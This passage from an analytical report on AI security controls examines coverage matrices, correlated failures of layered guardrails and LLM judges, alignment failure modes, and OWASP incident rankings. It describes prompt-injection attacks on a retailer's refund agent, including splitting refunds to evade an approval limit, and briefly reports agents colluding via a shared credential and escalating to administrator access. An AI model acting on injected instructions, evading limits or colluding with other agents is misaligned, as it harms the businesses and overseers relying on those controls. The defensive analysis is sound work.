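- *Robustness* is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid the signal that a rule looks for. A rule that looks for a certain file name has low robustness because the attacker can rename the file. A rule based on something the attack can't do without is more robust.
- *Precision* is how well the signal separates attacks from normal activity.

There can be a tradeoff between how precisely a sign identifies an attack and how hard it is for the attacker to avoid. An attacker may be unable to avoid starting a program, but ordinary users start programs all day. A file name used by only one piece of malware is precise, but the attacker can easily change it.

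The retailer's filter has an implementation coverage of 1/4 because it checks the text of emails but not images, stored notes or forum posts. Its robustness is low because an attacker can evade it by changing the wording. The approval limit is more robust because nobody can obtain £400 in one payment without requesting £400. An attacker can still split the amount into smaller payments.

Precision depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose the retailer receives 5,000 honest emails and 20 malicious ones in a month. The filter catches 17 of the malicious emails and wrongly flags 50 (1%) of the honest ones. Only 17 of the 67 flagged emails (25%) are attacks. Staff who find that three in four alerts are false may stop reading them carefully.

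MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has built a calculator that scores detection rules automatically. Its case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon found that high technique coverage can hide gaps in implementation coverage.

The calculator analyses what rules look for, but it doesn't launch attacks or check that the rules are switched on. A team could get a high score for a rule that isn't running, so the score still measures claimed coverage, though in more detail. The scoring covers Windows event logs, so a team with an AI agent would have to list the implementations itself. The idea is still easy to borrow, and even a rough list of four routes is more informative than a single tick.

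### The NIST proof about fixed safeguards

Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that a company can't avoid all this testing by finding a set of safeguards that always works. Apostol Vassilev is a NIST scientist and the lead author of the agency's 2025 attack taxonomy. NIST announced in June that his paper, published in May, proves no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

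The argument adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement. Vassilev imagines a *checker*, a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof. The theorem is that for any checker there is some true statement about forbidden prompts that it can never verify. The proof goes like this:

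1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to one gives a longer one.
2. Choose a large number *n*. For a forbidden prompt *x*, consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits".
3. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
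4. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. Someone could then write a program that tries every forbidden prompt and every possible proof until the checker accepts one, and then outputs that prompt.
5. The only part of this program that grows with *n* is the number *n* itself, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down. If *n* is a million, that is about 20 bits. For a large enough *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
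6. But it outputs a prompt that supposedly only longer programs can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any of these prompts.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. I don't think this follows from the theorem. The checker can't verify a statement about the length of the programs that output a prompt, but a guardrail needs to decide something else, which is whether the prompt is forbidden.

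For example, suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "refund". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies, and no checker can verify all the true statements about the programs that output them. But a one-line search for the word still blocks every forbidden prompt.

The conclusion is more plausible for policies that depend on what a prompt means or does, which are the ones companies care about. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) supports a version of the conclusion for programs. The paper considers a guardrail that decides whether an agent may run a piece of code. The guardrail is *sound* if it blocks every dangerous program, and *complete* if it blocks only dangerous ones. If "dangerous" depends on what programs do, no algorithm can be both sound and complete, except in trivial cases such as when every program is dangerous.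 A finite blacklist can't even be sound, because there are infinitely many dangerous programs.

A guardrail can still be sound if it also blocks some harmless programs. The retailer's approval limit similarly delays every refund above £50, honest or not, but no wording can make the software pay £400 without a person's approval. The attacker would have to fool that person or find a bug in the refund software.

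Vassilev's main theorem also assumes that prompts can have any length. Real models accept a limited amount of text, so someone could in principle list every forbidden prompt, but the list would be far too long to be practical. There are 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, possible 100-character messages using only 26 letters and a space. Vassilev gives a second theorem for this case, but it is also about program length, so it leaves the same gap.

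NIST reports that Vassilev recommends continually looking for new attacks, updating the guardrails when one is found, and limiting the damage so that the system can recover quickly. The aim is to make an attack require more resources than attackers have. This advice doesn't depend on the proof, and the experiments with adaptive attacks are a better reason to follow it. The proof doesn't provide a method for finding a prompt that works, so defenders can still make the search harder.

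### What to write in a cell

A tick has no room for any of these differences. The retailer could instead record six things in each cell:

1. *Control and scope.* Name the control and the routes it covers.
2. *Evidence that it runs.* Give a recent log entry or setting, with its date.
3. *Test strength.* Use the scale below.
4. *Result.* Count only attacks that work when the control is off, and note which control stopped them.
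5. *Test date and versions.* Include the version of the model and of the control.
6. *Retest.* Set a date, and retest earlier if the model, the prompt or the control changes.

The scale for test strength could have four levels:

- *0, untested.* Nobody has tried to make the control fail.
- *1, fixed.* Testers used a set list of attacks, or staged one known failure.
- *2, varied.* Testers changed the wording, the route or the circumstances.
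- *3, adaptive.* Testers knew how the control worked and kept adjusting their attacks.

Level 3 doesn't apply to accidents such as the mistaken refund, because nobody is trying to get around the control.

Suppose the retailer spends a week in November on new tests. It finds that an expert gets past the filter on the sixth attempt, but can't get a refund above £50 without approval. The main entries might look like this:

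| Threat | Control and scope | Evidence that it runs | Strength | Result | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected refund | Injection filter, email text only | Blocked an email on December 2 | 3 | Failed on the sixth attempt | November 24 |
| Injected refund | Approval limit, refunds above £50 | Held a refund on December 1 | 3 | Held all 30 large refunds, paid four of £49 | November 24 |
| Order disclosure | Identity check, sender address only | Log entry from December 2 | 1 | Failed with a forged address | November 23 |
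| Poisoned answer | None | None | 0 | None | Never |
| Mistaken refund | Approval limit, refunds above £50 | Held a refund on December 1 | 2 | Held all 12 staged errors above £50 | November 25 |
| Split refunds | Repeat-refund alert | Switched off on December 2 | 0 | None | Never |

Tested coverage, as defined earlier, is now 40%, because for two of the five threats, a running control has stopped a trial. The retailer should report the strength of the tests next to that figure (level 3 for one threat and level 2 for the other) and mention the £49 refunds.

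A control that stops all *n* attacks in a test may still fail on later ones. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 10% for the 30 large refunds. The formula assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test, but an adaptive attacker will try to make theirs different. The retailer has better evidence than this count that the approval limit works, because an engineer can read the few lines of code that enforce it. Engineers can't check in the same way how a language model will respond to a new email.

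## Whether several layers add up

The retailer's row for injected refunds has three controls: the injection filter, the instruction to treat email as data, and the approval limit. How much safer this row is than a row with one control depends on how often the same attack gets past all three, so a reader who only counts the controls in the matrix may overestimate the protection.

### The argument for defence in depth

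*Defence in depth* means putting several controls in an attacker's way, so that one can fail without causing harm. The argument for it has three premises:

1. Every control misses some attacks.
2. An attack does harm only if it gets past every control.
3. The controls fail independently. If one control misses an attack, the next is no more likely than usual to miss it too.

If all three hold, the chance of harm is the product of the miss rates. Three controls that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states the claim this way and notes that the result needs correcting where the controls' misses are not independent.

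Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. But if they always fail on the same occasions, the chance of harm stays at 10%.

The tests in the previous section leave little doubt about the first premise. The second fails more often than a matrix suggests, because controls in the same row may act on different attacks. For a £49 refund, only two of the retailer's three controls apply, because the approval limit doesn't cover small amounts. The third is the hardest to check, because teams usually test one control at a time.

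### One shared cause

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and half of each layer's misses come from one shared cause, such as a trick that none of them detects. Out of 1,000 attacks, 50 use the trick and get past all three layers. Each layer also misses 50 of the other 950, independently of the other layers.

Call each layer's miss rate *p*, and the share of attacks that defeat every layer through the shared cause *c*. Let *q* be the chance that a layer misses one of the remaining attacks. Then *p* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*, which gives:

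*q* = (*p* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

joint miss rate of *k* layers = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*^*k*

With *p* at 10% and *c* at 5%, *q* is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%. Three layers jointly miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5.01% of attacks. That is about fifty times the 0.1% they would miss if they failed independently.

| Layers | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses if half are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
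| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.00% |

The second layer nearly halves the misses, but later layers add almost nothing. No number of layers can bring the rate below 5%.

Reliability engineers call the shared fraction of a component's failures the *beta factor*, which is 0.5 in this example. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the same formula to AI systems that audit other AI systems. It reports that the engineering standard IEC 61508 puts this factor between about 0.005 and 0.05 for electronic safety systems whose channels are deliberately built differently. Even at 0.05, the three layers above would miss about 0.6% of attacks, six times the rate if they failed independently.

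The formula assumes that the shared cause defeats either every layer or none. In practice, attacks may vary gradually in how hard they are to catch. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare a model of each assumption. Both models predict that one reviewer misses 10% of attacks and two miss 4.9%, but for nine reviewers the shared-cause model predicts 4.6% and the gradual model 0.9%. A team that has tested its controls only in pairs therefore can't tell whether adding more would help.

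### What layers can share

Several kinds of dependency can make controls fail together:

- *The same kind of model.* If the filter and the agent run on the same model, wording that fools one may fool the other. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for having several models jointly certify a decision, treats a shared model family, prompt template or document store as a reason to expect joint failures.
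- *One credential.* OpenAI, which concluded from the Hugging Face incident that controls should be independent, had given many research workloads the same login to a software-package service. Agents used it to leave each other messages, and in June they exploited a flaw that turned it into administrator access.
- *One log.* If the retailer's repeat-refund alert and its monthly fraud review both read the refund log, a fault in that log blinds both.
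- *One supplier.* A company that uses a model through a public API relies on the provider for three of the five layers that Zhou and colleagues describe. One bad update could weaken the model and the provider's own filters on the same day.
- *One mistaken assumption.* The retailer's filter and instruction both assume that attacks arrive by email, so a forum post gets past both even if they share no software.

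Controls can also fail together even when they share nothing, because some cases are hard for all of them. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 programs written independently to one specification failed together far more often than would be expected if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a newer test of programs written by twelve AI models for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

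### How often safeguards fail together

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint failures among controls that check an agent's actions before they run. One control was a set of 174 text-matching rules. The others were *judges*, language models that read a proposed action and decide whether to allow it. Yang used 560 actions that the controls should have blocked:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Predicted joint misses | Actual joint misses |
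|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two judges come very close to the worked example, in which two layers that share half their misses let through 5.3%. The rules and the judge are close to independent.

Yang also converts each result into the number of independent layers that would have missed as much:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(*g*)

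Here *g* is the geometric mean of the controls' separate miss rates. The two judges are worth about 1.3 layers. Using judges from different companies helped little. A pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek was worth 1.3 to 1.4 layers, depending on whether referring an action to a person counts as catching it. One judge missed 1.4% of the actions if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't, so a matrix should credit referrals only if somebody is there to deal with them.

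A control's own accuracy was a poor predictor of how much it added to the other controls. When Yang added rules for cloud services to the rule layer, the layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

These results come from fixed collections of actions, with no attacker adapting to the controls. The rules missed 53% of the actions in one collection about cloud services and similar systems, so a control can fail independently and still be weak. On another team's collection, the pairs of rules and judges were about midway between complete dependence and independence. Yang concludes only that the main data show no detectable correlation between the rules and the judges, not that they are independent.

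#### A stack under adaptive attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did use attackers who knew the defences. They put seven safeguards against jailbreaks around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. Without safeguards, 74% of attacks succeeded. One safeguard, a separate model that classifies prompts and responses, cut this to 3% alone, so the researchers also tested the other six without it. There are several ways to estimate how many attacks would get past those six:

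| Method | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Multiply the six separate success rates | 14% |
| Count the harmful requests that beat all six when attacked separately | 47% |
| Attack the assembled stack | 57% |
| Attack the strongest of the six alone | 65% |

Multiplying the layers' individual failure rates would have understated the risk by a factor of four. The six layers together had a failure rate of 57.3%, only about 7 percentage points lower than the best layer alone (64.7%), and none of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member.

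Some harmful requests are easier to get the model to answer than others, and allowing for this removed 71% of the correlation among the six safeguards' failures. No pair failed together detectably more often than two separate runs of the same attack on the unprotected model. Shared components were therefore not clearly the cause. If the difficulty of the requests is the main cause, replacing one safeguard with a similar one from another supplier may not help much.

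The strongest safeguard let through 3% of one type of attack but 19% of another, even though the second attacker made far fewer attempts. The full stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 8 for the unprotected model. Results could differ for larger models or for prompt injection, which the study didn't test.

#### Panels of AI judges

Studies of AI judges outside security find similar overlaps. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The number of effectively independent votes among *n* judges is:

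*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *r*, the average correlation between two judges' errors, was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, although the panel beat every individual judge. Mixing model families therefore helps somewhat, but much less than the number of judges suggests.

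The studies disagree about the role of difficulty. On the same 1,000 questions, Kohli attributes only 7 to 14% of the panel's shortfall to hard questions. Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for 32 to 62% of joint failures, depending on the method. The tasks and measures differ, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but a team shouldn't assume it knows why its controls fail together.

### Failure modes shared by alignment techniques

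Dung and Mai ask whether *alignment techniques*, methods for making a model behave as people intend, would fail under the same conditions. They examine seven:

- *RLHF* trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- *RLAIF* uses another AI's ratings, based on written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong generalization* trains a capable model with feedback from a less capable supervisor.
- *Debate* has two AIs argue in front of a human judge.
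- *Representation engineering* finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
- *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.
- *Iterated amplification* has a person split tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined result.

They compare these with seven *failure modes*, conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing:

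| Failure mode | Techniques at risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to accept the cost of safety | 2 | 1 |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | 1 |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude | 3 | 1 |
| Training on a narrow task causes misbehaviour in many areas | 4 | 0 |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | 4 | 0 |
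| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | 6 | 0 |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization are the easiest to adopt, and they share five of the seven failure modes. A developer that used all three could list three controls in a matrix, but any one of those five failure modes might defeat them all. Debate and representation engineering clearly share only the last failure mode, so Dung and Mai recommend studying how to combine them. They also argue that a technique with unusual failure modes can deserve priority over a more reliable one that fails in the usual ways.

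Dung and Mai describe the analysis as exploratory, and its main weakness is that the table contains no probabilities. Two techniques may both be vulnerable to deception but fail on different occasions, and the table doesn't show how often they would fail together. They also chose general failure modes, which are the ones that techniques are most likely to share, and left out monitoring and other controls on deployed systems. The first failure mode is mostly about whether anyone adopts a technique, not whether it works once adopted.

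The paper is also inconsistent in places. Its text suggests that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but its table marks the technique as safe from both. These problems make the individual counts unreliable, but they aren't a reason to assume that the techniques are independent. The three techniques in common use overlap because they all adjust a pretrained model using feedback.

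### What dependent layers still add

A second layer reduces risk whenever it stops anything the first misses. In the worked example, it cut the miss rate from 10% to 5.3%, which may well justify its cost.

Even a layer that eventually fails can make an attack slower and more expensive. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. FAR.AI, a research organization, estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold among four leading models. For the two strongest, it found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. These figures show that imperfect defences can greatly increase the effort or money an attack takes, but they compare whole systems, so they don't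 show how much of the difference came from adding layers.

Delay also gives defenders time to respond. The expert who beat the retailer's filter on the sixth attempt had five emails blocked first, which would warn anyone reading the filter's alerts.

Layers help more when they work in different ways. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, combined a *probe*, a small detector that reads the main model's internal activity, with a separate model that reads the conversation. The combination stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while combining two separate models gave only a modest gain. But a layer that works differently isn't necessarily useful. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, one probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of the adaptive attacks on Vicuna.

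Controls outside the model differ even more. The approval limit checks an amount, so wording that fools the filter has no effect on it. This is a strong reason to combine filters with permissions, although Yang's evidence for it is indirect because the rules in that experiment still matched text. Permissions can still fail along with the agent. If staff approve refunds after reading the agent's summary, an injected email could mislead both the agent and the staff.

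### Recording shared dependencies

A coverage matrix can show these dependencies if the team records the model, supplier, credentials, data and design assumptions that each control relies on. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend recording the running configuration, because a component may load fewer rules than its name and version suggest. If a supplier won't disclose something a control relies on, their rule is not to count that control as independent.

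The team can then take each dependency in turn and ask which controls would survive if it failed. Suppose the retailer's filter vendor won't disclose which model it uses, and one administrator login can change all three controls:

| What goes wrong | Injection filter | Instruction | Approval limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack comes through a forum post | Fails | Fails | Works |
| The wording fools the agent's model | Unknown, so count as failing | Fails | Works |
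| The attacker asks for £49 | Works | Works | Fails |
| Someone steals the administrator login | Fails | Fails | Fails |

"Works" means only that the problem in that row doesn't disable the control, which may still miss the attack for other reasons. The first two rows show that the filter and the instruction often amount to one layer. No control works in the last row, so the retailer should fix that problem first, for example by requiring a separate login to change the approval limit. A £49 request in a forum post combines the first and third rows and also gets past every control, so the team should check likely combinations as well as single failures.

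The retailer should also test its controls on the same attacks. Suppose it sends 200 malicious emails to the filter and to a test copy of the agent with the filter off. The filter misses 30 and the agent obeys 40. If the two controls failed independently, we would expect six emails to beat both (200 × 0.15 × 0.20), but the retailer finds 24. By Yang's formula, the filter and the instructed agent together count as about 1.2 layers.

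The retailer then sends all 200 emails through the complete system, with simulated payments. The same 24 get past the filter and fool the agent. The approval limit holds the 19 requests for more than £50, staff reject them, and the system pays the other five. The retailer can record "five of 200 got past all three controls" for the whole row, followed by the strength and date of the test.

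## Whether coverage predicts incidents

A team that raises its coverage score usually hopes to have fewer incidents as a result. That depends on the threat list including the kinds of failure that will later happen, and on organizations with controls for more of the list suffering less harm. Either could be true without the other. A list could include every future failure while the controls companies buy do nothing, or a high score could go with fewer incidents only because careful companies both fill in matrices and avoid incidents.

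Both claims are about *predictive validity*, the degree to which a score taken now forecasts an outcome measured later. A match with the incidents is therefore weak evidence for either claim if people chose the categories, labels or scores after they knew what happened.

### Fitting incidents to categories afterwards

One of OWASP's round-ups of AI security incidents covers major incidents from January 1 to April 11, 2026, and isn't meant to be exhaustive (OWASP, 2026). According to Claw Times, a news site, the round-up assigns each incident to entries in two OWASP lists, one for language model applications and one for agents. The cases include GrafanaGhost, a way to extract data through indirect prompt injection against the AI features of the monitoring tool Grafana. In another case, attackers exploited a flaw in the agent-building tool Flowise to run their own code.

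Broad categories can fit almost any incident, so a match does not show that the lists predicted these incidents. Suppose a typical incident has a 15% chance of fitting any given category, independently of the others. With 20 categories across the two lists, the chance that it fits at least one is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or 96%, so nearly all such incidents would match even if the lists' authors had no foresight.

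A match can also have nothing to do with the victim's controls. The round-up includes a breach of Mexican government agencies. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* reports that the attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to automate reconnaissance and exploit development. The attackers' use of AI tools is separate from the security of any AI system the agencies ran, so an agency with a perfect coverage matrix for its own chatbot could have suffered the same breach.

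The later round-ups have similar limits. The second-quarter one covers six selected cases. In the third-quarter one, OWASP aligns the cases with the 2026 edition of its list for language model applications, which came out on August 3, after the first month of incidents.

To test the lists as forecasts, researchers would have to set the categories, and the share of incidents they expect in each, before the period begins. They would then collect every incident that meets a set definition, or a random sample of them, and have people who don't know the forecast label them. The labelers would also need a "none of these" option, so that incidents outside a list's categories could count against it.

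### The 2025 list against a year of software flaws

One study allows a rough test. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 GitHub security advisories (public notices of security flaws in software packages) that mention components related to language models. GitHub published them between January 2025 and January 2026. The researchers removed advisories that affected unrelated packages, drew a random sample of 100, and had two people independently label each with categories from OWASP's 2025 list. OWASP published that list in November 2024, so its order was fixed before the period began.

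| 2025 rank | Category | Advisories (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 18 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| 3 | Supply chain | 44 |
| 4 | Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| 5 | Improper output handling | 12 |
| 6 | Excessive agency | 20 |
| 7 | System prompt leakage | 0 |
| 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
| 9 | Misinformation | 0 |
| 10 | Unbounded consumption | 17 |

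The numbers add up to more than 100 because 37 advisories have several labels.

The rank correlation between OWASP's ranking and the number of advisories is about 0.53, on a scale from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relationship) to −1 (the reverse order). The list did somewhat better than a random order, but with only ten categories, a correlation below about 0.65 isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. The ranking was furthest off on unbounded consumption, which OWASP ranked last but which tied for fourth in the advisories. OWASP moved it up to sixth in 2026.

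The comparison has other limits. OWASP ranks risks by importance, which includes how much damage they do, while the table only counts them. The source is also skewed towards some categories. A flaw in a third-party package is nearly always a supply chain problem for the people who install it, so the 44 probably reflects where the researchers looked. Advisories also record flaws that someone found, whether or not anyone used them to cause harm.

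### The incidents behind the 2026 list

For its 2026 edition, OWASP checked its ranking against incident records for the first time. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, then built classifiers to sort them. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to sort, and the other 1,075 (14%) did not count towards any category.

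The project then combined the practitioners' vote with the incident data, giving the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. Its leaders said that one noisy year of data shouldn't overrule the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. The incidents' share was enough to move an entry by a tier where the vote and the incident data differed widely.

They were furthest apart for two categories:

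| Category | Practitioners' vote | Incidents alone | Published rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 7 |

According to Invicti, the two sources fully agreed on only one entry, sensitive information disclosure. Both also supported ranking excessive agency high. Mend.io, which sells software-security tools, attributes the rise of unbounded consumption to the vote.

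The weights alone don't explain the published order. Suppose OWASP had taken a weighted average of the ranks, where a lower score is better. Prompt injection came first in the vote and at best eleventh by incidents, so it would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. If full agreement on disclosure means that it came second by both measures, it would have scored 2 and taken first place.

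OWASP must therefore have used scores that reflect how large the gaps were, or adjusted the result by judgement. The first is easy to illustrate with invented points out of 100:

| | Vote | Incidents | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 | 10 | 77.5 |
| Disclosure, if it does fairly well in the vote | 70 | 90 | 75 |
| Disclosure, if it does very well in the vote | 80 | 90 | 82.5 |

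Prompt injection ranks first in the first case but not in the second, although the order of the vote is the same in both. Invicti and ReversingLabs both report the weights, but neither describes the scores that OWASP multiplied by them. ReversingLabs reports that the 75/25 weighting determined every rank, while Invicti says prompt injection stayed first mainly because of an argument about defences.

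A better method would be to choose the weight that most accurately predicts the following year's incidents, but that would take several years of data, and OWASP has only one. Nobody can use these 6,639 incidents to test the 2026 list, because they helped determine its order. The OWASP GenAI Security Project describes the exercise as testing expertise against real incidents, which is a fair description of the vote but not of the final ranking.

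The high count for misinformation measures how often it appeared in the records, not how much it cost, so it doesn't support Mend.io's conclusion that the most expensive failures have no attacker. One stolen database could cost more than a thousand embarrassing chatbot answers.

Misinformation's rank probably also depends on how many records OWASP took from each source. Shifat and colleagues found no misinformation in 100 advisories, which they suggest may reflect what gets reported. People who maintain a vulnerability database have little reason to record that a model was wrong, so OWASP's misinformation cases probably came mostly from the AI-harm database. If half the records in that database concern misinformation, and it supplies 30% of the corpus, misinformation makes up 15% of all incidents. If it supplies 10%, the share falls to 5%.

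### Testing the "defense effect"

Prompt injection came first in the vote but low in the incidents. OWASP calls this a "defense effect", arguing that teams "fight injection hard", so few successful attacks reach a public database, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

The idea is plausible. A risk can be severe without controls and rare with them, and a company that dropped its controls because it had few incidents could be making a bad mistake. But the number of public records depends on several things besides defences:

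records = attempts × share that succeed × share noticed × share made public × share filed correctly

With invented numbers, four quite different situations lead to the same count:

| Situation | Attempts | Succeed | Noticed | Made public | Filed correctly | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defences work | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 20 |
| Few people attack | 10,000 | 10% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 20 |
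| Victims keep quiet | 1,000,000 | 1% | 20% | 2% | 50% | 20 |
| Records end up in other categories | 1,000,000 | 1% | 20% | 20% | 5% | 20 |

The first two rows have 1,000 successful attacks and the last two have 10,000. OWASP can't tell from a low count which situation it is looking at.

The explanation also has to account for other categories. Companies work hard to prevent the disclosure of private data too, yet it ranked high in the incident records. The explanation would hold only if defences against injection were unusually successful, but the adaptive attacks described earlier beat most published defences more than 90% of the time. Filters may still stop most ordinary attempts, and limits on agents may prevent the harm when an injection succeeds.

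The argument is also hard to disprove as OWASP uses it. OWASP attributes a low count to working defences and keeps prompt injection in first place, but a high count would also have kept it there.

#### What the databases record

Vulnerability databases organize advisories by software package, and each advisory names the affected versions and the type of coding error. A flaw in a popular agent framework fits this format, but a successful injection against the retailer's support agent would produce no advisory, because the agent is a private system that no one else can install.

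Even when an advisory involves prompt injection, the record may not show it. Shifat and colleagues describe a flaw in spacy-llm, a package that connects language models to text-processing software. The advisory correctly labels the flaw as code injection, but the label doesn't show that the attack works through prompt templates. They find that the advisory format has no field for whether a language model was involved.

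#### Labels and classifier errors

Prompt injection ranked third in the hand-labelled sample, with 18 of 100 advisories (95% confidence interval about 12% to 27%), far higher than a rank outside the top ten. Much of the difference could come from how the labels work.

Shifat and colleagues allowed several labels per advisory. Of the 18 advisories labelled prompt injection, ten also had the label improper output handling, ten had excessive agency, and seven had all three labels. At least 13 of the 18 therefore had another label. If each advisory could have only one label, and prompt injection was never chosen over another label, five or fewer would have counted as prompt injection. In a typical case, an attacker's prompt changes the values that a model passes to a tool, and the tool runs them as a command. Whether to file this under prompt injection, output handling or excessive agency is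 a matter of judgement.

The number of categories could also matter. If the classifiers sorted incidents into all 20 candidate risks, they may have put some injection incidents in a narrower category instead of the main one.

Plain mistakes have a larger effect than one might expect. If *s* is the share of a category's incidents that a classifier recognizes, *f* is the share of other incidents that it wrongly adds, and *π* is the category's true share, then:

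measured share = *s* × *π* + *f* × (1 − *π*)

Suppose 2% of incidents truly involve misinformation. A classifier that recognizes 90% of them and wrongly labels 5% of the others as misinformation would put the share at 6.7%, more than three times the true figure. Sorting these records is hard even for people. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.76 before they discussed their differences, even though they could look up what each package does.

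The 1,075 incidents that OWASP couldn't classify might also change the ranking. They make up 14% of the corpus, and there is no reason to assume they are spread across the categories like the others. A victim who doesn't know how an attack worked will write a vague report, and an injection attack is harder to reconstruct than a login with a stolen password, so injection attacks may be overrepresented among the unclassified incidents.

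#### Incidents nobody reports

The retailer would gain nothing by announcing that a hidden instruction had cost it £49. It may not even know this happened, since a fraudulent refund looks like a legitimate one in the accounts.

New reporting rules may help a little. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is…*, notes that a European reporting duty took effect on September 11, 2026, but describes it as aimed elsewhere. The duty, part of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, applies to manufacturers of digital products, so the company that makes the retailer's agent software might have to report a flaw that attackers are exploiting, but the retailer probably wouldn't have to report a bad refund.

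If two databases collect incidents separately, their overlap gives a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Suppose one has 120 injection incidents, another has 80, and 16 appear in both. The second database contains 16 of the first one's 120 incidents, or 13.3%. If it contains the same share of all injection incidents, the total is 80 ÷ 0.133, or about 600. The two databases together have 184, so about 416 are missing from both. The real total would probably be higher, because famous incidents tend to get into every database, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

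#### What data on attempts would decide

Each explanation leads to a different prediction about data that companies, suppliers and insurers already hold:

| Explanation | What to measure | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Defences work | Attempts and successes at well and poorly defended companies | Many attempts at both, with successes mostly at the poorly defended ones |
| Few people attack | Attempts in logs | Few attempts anywhere |
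| Victims keep quiet | Insurance claims and incident responders' files | Many more cases in private files than in public ones |
| Records end up in other categories | A hand-labelled random sample of OWASP's corpus | A much larger share for prompt injection |

Attempts are the most important of these. A company can't count them from its filter's alerts alone, because those leave out any attempts the filter misses. It would also need people to check a random sample of the messages that got through. If the retailer's staff check 500 of 5,000 unflagged emails and find one hidden instruction, they can estimate about ten in the whole set, but an estimate based on one case is very rough.

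The last row is the easiest to check because OWASP already has the records. Until someone checks it, mislabelling and the format of the databases seem to be better-supported explanations than the defense effect, because there is at least direct evidence that both exist. The defense effect could still account for part of the gap.

A low count in these databases is weak evidence that an attack is rare and equally weak evidence that defences are working, so it doesn't mean prompt injection should rank lower.

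### Do organizations with more controls have fewer incidents?

Conventional computer security has more evidence on this, mostly from insurance. When a company applies for cyber insurance, it fills in a questionnaire about its controls. The insurer or broker later sees whether the company makes a claim, so the answers come before the outcomes.

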